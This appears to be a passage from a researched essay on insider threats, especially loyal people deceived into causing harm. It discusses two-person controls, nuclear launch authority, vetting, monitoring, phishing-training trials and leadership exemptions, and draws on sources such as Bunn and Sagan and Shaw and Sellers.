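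An experimental computer system called ISE-T goes further by making two administrators do the same job separately. Each makes the change on a separate copy of the system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the designers asked users to plant a hidden way into the system, no two did it the same way, so ISE-T detected every attempt. ISE-T would be less useful against deception, because two administrators who believed the same false instruction might make identical changes.

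For a nuclear first strike, a separate team of analysts could examine the original recordings and images without seeing the president's briefing. The second official could then record a judgement before hearing what the president wanted. This would be expensive, and sometimes there is only one source, as there nearly was with Curveball. In that case the official should at least know that several agencies' reports depend on the same person.

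Separate evidence is of little use if the second person is afraid to object. The Air Force requires technicians to stop a wrong step, so a junior technician who interrupts a senior one is following orders. Kehler, by contrast, could not say what would happen if he told a president he was not ready to proceed. A law could settle this by prohibiting a strike until the second official had agreed in writing and given reasons.

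Even one open dissenter can make it easier for others to speak up. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a group give a plainly wrong answer went along with it about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. But appointing someone to disagree may not have the same effect. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed improved a group's thinking more than one playing devil's advocate. An official with a duty to dissent should therefore have a specific task, such as finding a fact that would be true only if the intelligence were false.

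The second person also needs enough time to do this work. An AI company can usually wait a day before copying a model's weights, and a bank can hold an unusual payment while someone calls the customer. A president considering a first strike will often have hours or days, but may have less than ten minutes after a warning of incoming missiles. That is enough time to ask what the sensors show but not to investigate a forgery. An official who had seen only the president's display would have little basis for refusing.

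## Whether insider-threat programmes catch a loyal person who is deceived

A second person may believe the same lie, so an organisation might hope to spot the deceived person before they act. Many organisations run insider-threat programmes, but these grew mostly out of cases of spying, sabotage and theft, in which the employee usually knew what they were doing.

### Where a deceived person fits

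*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates intentional from unintentional threats. It divides unintentional threats into negligence, in which people ignore rules they know, and accidents, such as clicking a link in a phishing email.

Deceived insiders fit poorly among accidental threats, though that is presumably where they would be classed. An operator who cuts off a city on a fake supervisor's orders means to do it, unlike someone who sends a document to the wrong address. Deception also differs from an accident because the deceiver can learn from a failed attempt and try again. *Categories of Insider Threats*, published by the American intelligence and security association INSA, has a broader definition that fits better. It includes any harm an insider causes "through action or inaction without malicious intent".

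Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, ask two separate questions about an insider: whether they know that the act is illicit and harmful, and how far someone outside is manipulating, directing or coercing them. Those questions separate the four main types:

| Type | Does the person know the act is wrong? | Is an outsider behind it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Yes | Sometimes | A spy who sells secrets |
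| Careless | They know the rule but expect no harm | Usually not | An employee who holds a secure door open for a stranger |
| Coerced | Yes | Yes | A bank official whose family is in robbers' hands |
| Deceived | No | Yes | An operator who obeys a fake supervisor |

Some definitions of an insider leave out people who are deceived. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust, which a deceived person arguably doesn't do. Britain's authority on personnel security now counts everyone with access as an insider, but until 2023 it counted only people who used their access, or meant to, for "unauthorised purposes".

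Specialists have studied this problem since at least 2014, when Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues were collecting cases in which outsiders had tricked employees, to look for patterns in them. Official advice has changed more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, for the first time in six years, and added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people.

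### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published by Shaw and Sellers in a CIA journal in 2015, describes a widely used model of how an employee becomes dangerous, called the "critical path". Some people start a job with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group. Stress then makes the problem worse. They begin to worry their colleagues, perhaps by breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel, and their managers ignore the problem or handle it badly. Very few employees go through all of these stages, and good management can still stop someone who has started.

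Thomas Dolce, a civilian US Army employee convicted of espionage, described a typical source of stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite a finding that 92% of insiders had suffered at least one bad event at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. These figures describe people who were caught, and many loyal employees also drink too much or get a bad review. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show how well these signs predict who will spy.

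The model is even less useful for finding a deceived insider. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people" do not commit hostile insider acts. That may be true, but a normal, well-adjusted person can be deceived into doing harm without being hostile.

The critical path is more likely to reveal slow manipulation. While an online friend gradually persuades an AI engineer to leak a model's weights, the engineer might grow resentful, quarrel with colleagues or mention the friend. Strain can also make someone easier to manipulate, as Lasse Collin's mental health problems may have done in the XZ case.

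### Vetting and the reliability programme

Vetting mostly examines a person's past. North American grid companies, for example, must confirm the identity of staff who have access to important control systems and check seven years of their criminal history. They must repeat the check at least every seven years. The check may exclude a known criminal, but a deceiver can still fool an honest operator the day after.

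Background checks often miss malicious people too. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan note that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant.

The US armed forces add continuing checks through the Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), it covers people whose duties involve nuclear weapons, the systems that control them, or the material that makes them explode. They must meet standards of mental stability and alertness, technical competence, and reliability. "Critical" positions require a Top Secret clearance and "controlled" positions a Secret one. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* sets similar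 standards for the department's own nuclear work and requires continuous evaluation for mental or physical disorders, alcohol abuse and illegal drugs.

A sober, stable and loyal officer could meet all these standards and still be deceived by a false report. The competence standard might help, because a well-trained officer is more likely to notice that the data make no sense, as officers did during the false alarm of June 1980.

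Certification doesn't guarantee honesty either. In January 2014 the Air Force said that 92 of about 190 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Investigators discovered the cheating by chance, while looking into illegal drugs. An independent review for the Pentagon that year criticised excessive inspection and paperwork across the nuclear forces, including in the reliability programme.

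### Monitoring what people do

Monitoring software records which files employees open, copy and send, and flags unusual activity regardless of motive. It could flag an engineer who copied a model's weights at midnight, whether the engineer was a thief or had been deceived by someone posing as an executive. Of the methods these programmes use, monitoring has the best chance of revealing a deception in progress.

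Monitoring works less well when the harmful action is a normal part of the job, such as a grid operator cutting off customers. Even when an alert is correct, someone has to understand it before the action takes effect. Rex Booth, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from an honest mistake or a stolen account.

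We have little good evidence about how much harm monitoring prevents. SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. That shows the problem is common, but not whether organisations with better monitoring lost less data. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, finds progress on some types of threat but significant gaps. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of who will become a threat.

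### Warnings that colleagues ignored

Programmes also depend on colleagues to report worrying behaviour, and they often don't. In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. As Bunn and Sagan recount, he had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years, and an FBI-led task force had seen his emails to a suspected terrorist. Yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and his colleagues at his previous post knew he would soon move to another one. Two offices of the task force each thought the other was watching his later messages.

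Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told others to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported these remarks. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

A more recent case suggests that the problem persists. Before the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira in 2023 for leaking classified documents, members of his Air National Guard unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had failed to report it properly, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people.

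People who overlook behaviour like this seem unlikely to report a loyal colleague who is following a plausible instruction. But there is more hope of catching deception. Reporting a strange message is easier than accusing a colleague, because nobody's career is at stake. A deceived person, unlike a spy, also has no reason of their own to hide what they are doing, so they may well mention it to someone who spots the lie. This is another reason the fraudsters who imitate executives insist on secrecy.

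Bunn and Sagan warn against worrying only about malicious insiders. The best evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 mainly to revive interest in the danger of anthrax. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into a Lithuanian nuclear plant's control computers to show that it needed better security. Bunn and Sagan conclude that screening for loyalty won't find people who make terrible judgments for reasons of their own. But on these accounts both men knew they were breaking the rules, whereas a deceived official may not be breaking any.

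### Why most alarms are false

As with cloned voices, even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 people have some dangerous access, and in a given year ten of them plan deliberate harm and ten others are about to act on a deceiver's lie.

Monitoring software flags 80% of the malicious people and 2% of everyone else. The deceived people seem normal, so it flags them at the same 2% rate. A stricter setting flags 40% of the malicious people and 0.1% of the ordinary and deceived people.

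| | Number of people | Flagged at the sensitive setting | Flagged at the strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Deceived | 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else | 19,980 | About 400 | About 20 |
| Share of flagged people who are malicious | | 2% | 17% |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would look into about 408 people, only eight of whom would be malicious. If each case took 20 hours, they would need four or five full-time staff. The strict setting would avoid most of that work but miss six of the ten malicious people.

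Neither setting would help investigators find deceived people. At the sensitive setting, the software would flag one about every five years. The chance that any given person was about to act on a lie would be about 1 in 2,000, flagged or not. If better software detected the unusual actions of half the deceived people, investigators would still have to find those five among more than 400 flagged people, perhaps within minutes.

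People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. Bunn and Sagan report that the site's new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of investigating, and those inside the building assumed the protesters' hammering was construction work.

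### What phishing training achieves

Training is the part of these programmes that deals most directly with deception. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a 2023 trial of phishing training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The centre randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent each employee a simulated phishing email every month for eight months. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, while the control group saw only an error message.

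On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. For the holiday message, the rate was 31% in the control group and between 30% and 32% in the trained groups. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

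The centre's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. People barely looked at the training pages, which probably helps explain the weak results. More than half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

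Other large trials have also had discouraging results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, where those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, training worked no better than emails warning employees of consequences if they failed again.

A difference of one or two percentage points in the click rate does little to stop an attacker who needs only one mistake. If ten people receive the holiday message and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 97.6% at the control group's rate and 97.1% at the rate of the trained group that did best on that message.

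The San Diego trial tested hospital staff on generic emails, so its results can't show how a central banker would respond to a tailored call. But they are a good reason not to rely on a short course to teach senior people to recognise deception. It would make more sense to have them practise how to handle any high-stakes request, such as by hanging up and calling back on a known number, though the trial didn't test that kind of practice.

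### The exemption at the top

The US president doesn't need a security clearance or certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, but the missile crews who would carry out a launch order do. British ministers, including the prime minister, don't go through the security vetting that their senior officials need. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch US nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

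This exemption has a democratic reason, because an official who could declare an elected leader unreliable would have power over the voters' choice. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. But it was written with illness and injury in mind, and a deceived president would seem able to serve.

British regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers before they take the job, and the bank must reassess their fitness every year. The chief executive of an AI company, by contrast, answers mainly to its board. Security staff at any company will find it awkward to investigate a chief executive who can dismiss them.

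Exempting leaders from vetting makes little difference to deception, because vetting would be unlikely to reveal that someone had been deceived. Exempting them from everyday security rules is more dangerous. While he was director of the CIA, John Deutch handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet. SecureWorld reports that the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. In 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, rejected advice to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in a temple. She feared that removing them would damage her reputation as a secular leader, and two of them killed her. None of these leaders is known to have acted on a lie, but a leader who can waive the rules can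 keep using a phone or an app that a deceiver can reach.

### Limiting the damage instead

Defenders of insider-threat programmes can reply that an organisation can limit the harm from a deception without detecting it. An engineer without access to a model's weights can't copy them, even if a fake executive tells them to. Logs record what a deceived employee did, so others can undo it. A loyal person who realises they were deceived will usually want to help, as the finance director in Singapore did by alerting the bank.

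This is a strong reply for most posts. Narrow access is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the lie. Easy reporting depends on how managers treat people who make mistakes. Shaw and Sellers describe a dismissed executive who later hacked his company and said security staff had driven him to it by humiliating him. An honest employee who expects similar treatment may stay silent for hours after realising a caller was fake. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that failing a phishing test would not affect their jobs.

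Organisations also have to rehearse recovery, which can be embarrassing. Bunn and Sagan describe how the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill in 2010 for an earthquake and a nuclear accident together. The national regulator advised that this would make residents anxious, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant in another prefecture.

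The reply is weakest where one person holds sole authority. Nobody can narrow a president's access to nuclear weapons without changing who may order their use. Logging may deter a thief who fears getting caught, but not an official who believes the order is right. A grid company can rehearse reconnecting a city after a false emergency, and a bank can rehearse freezing a payment, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.
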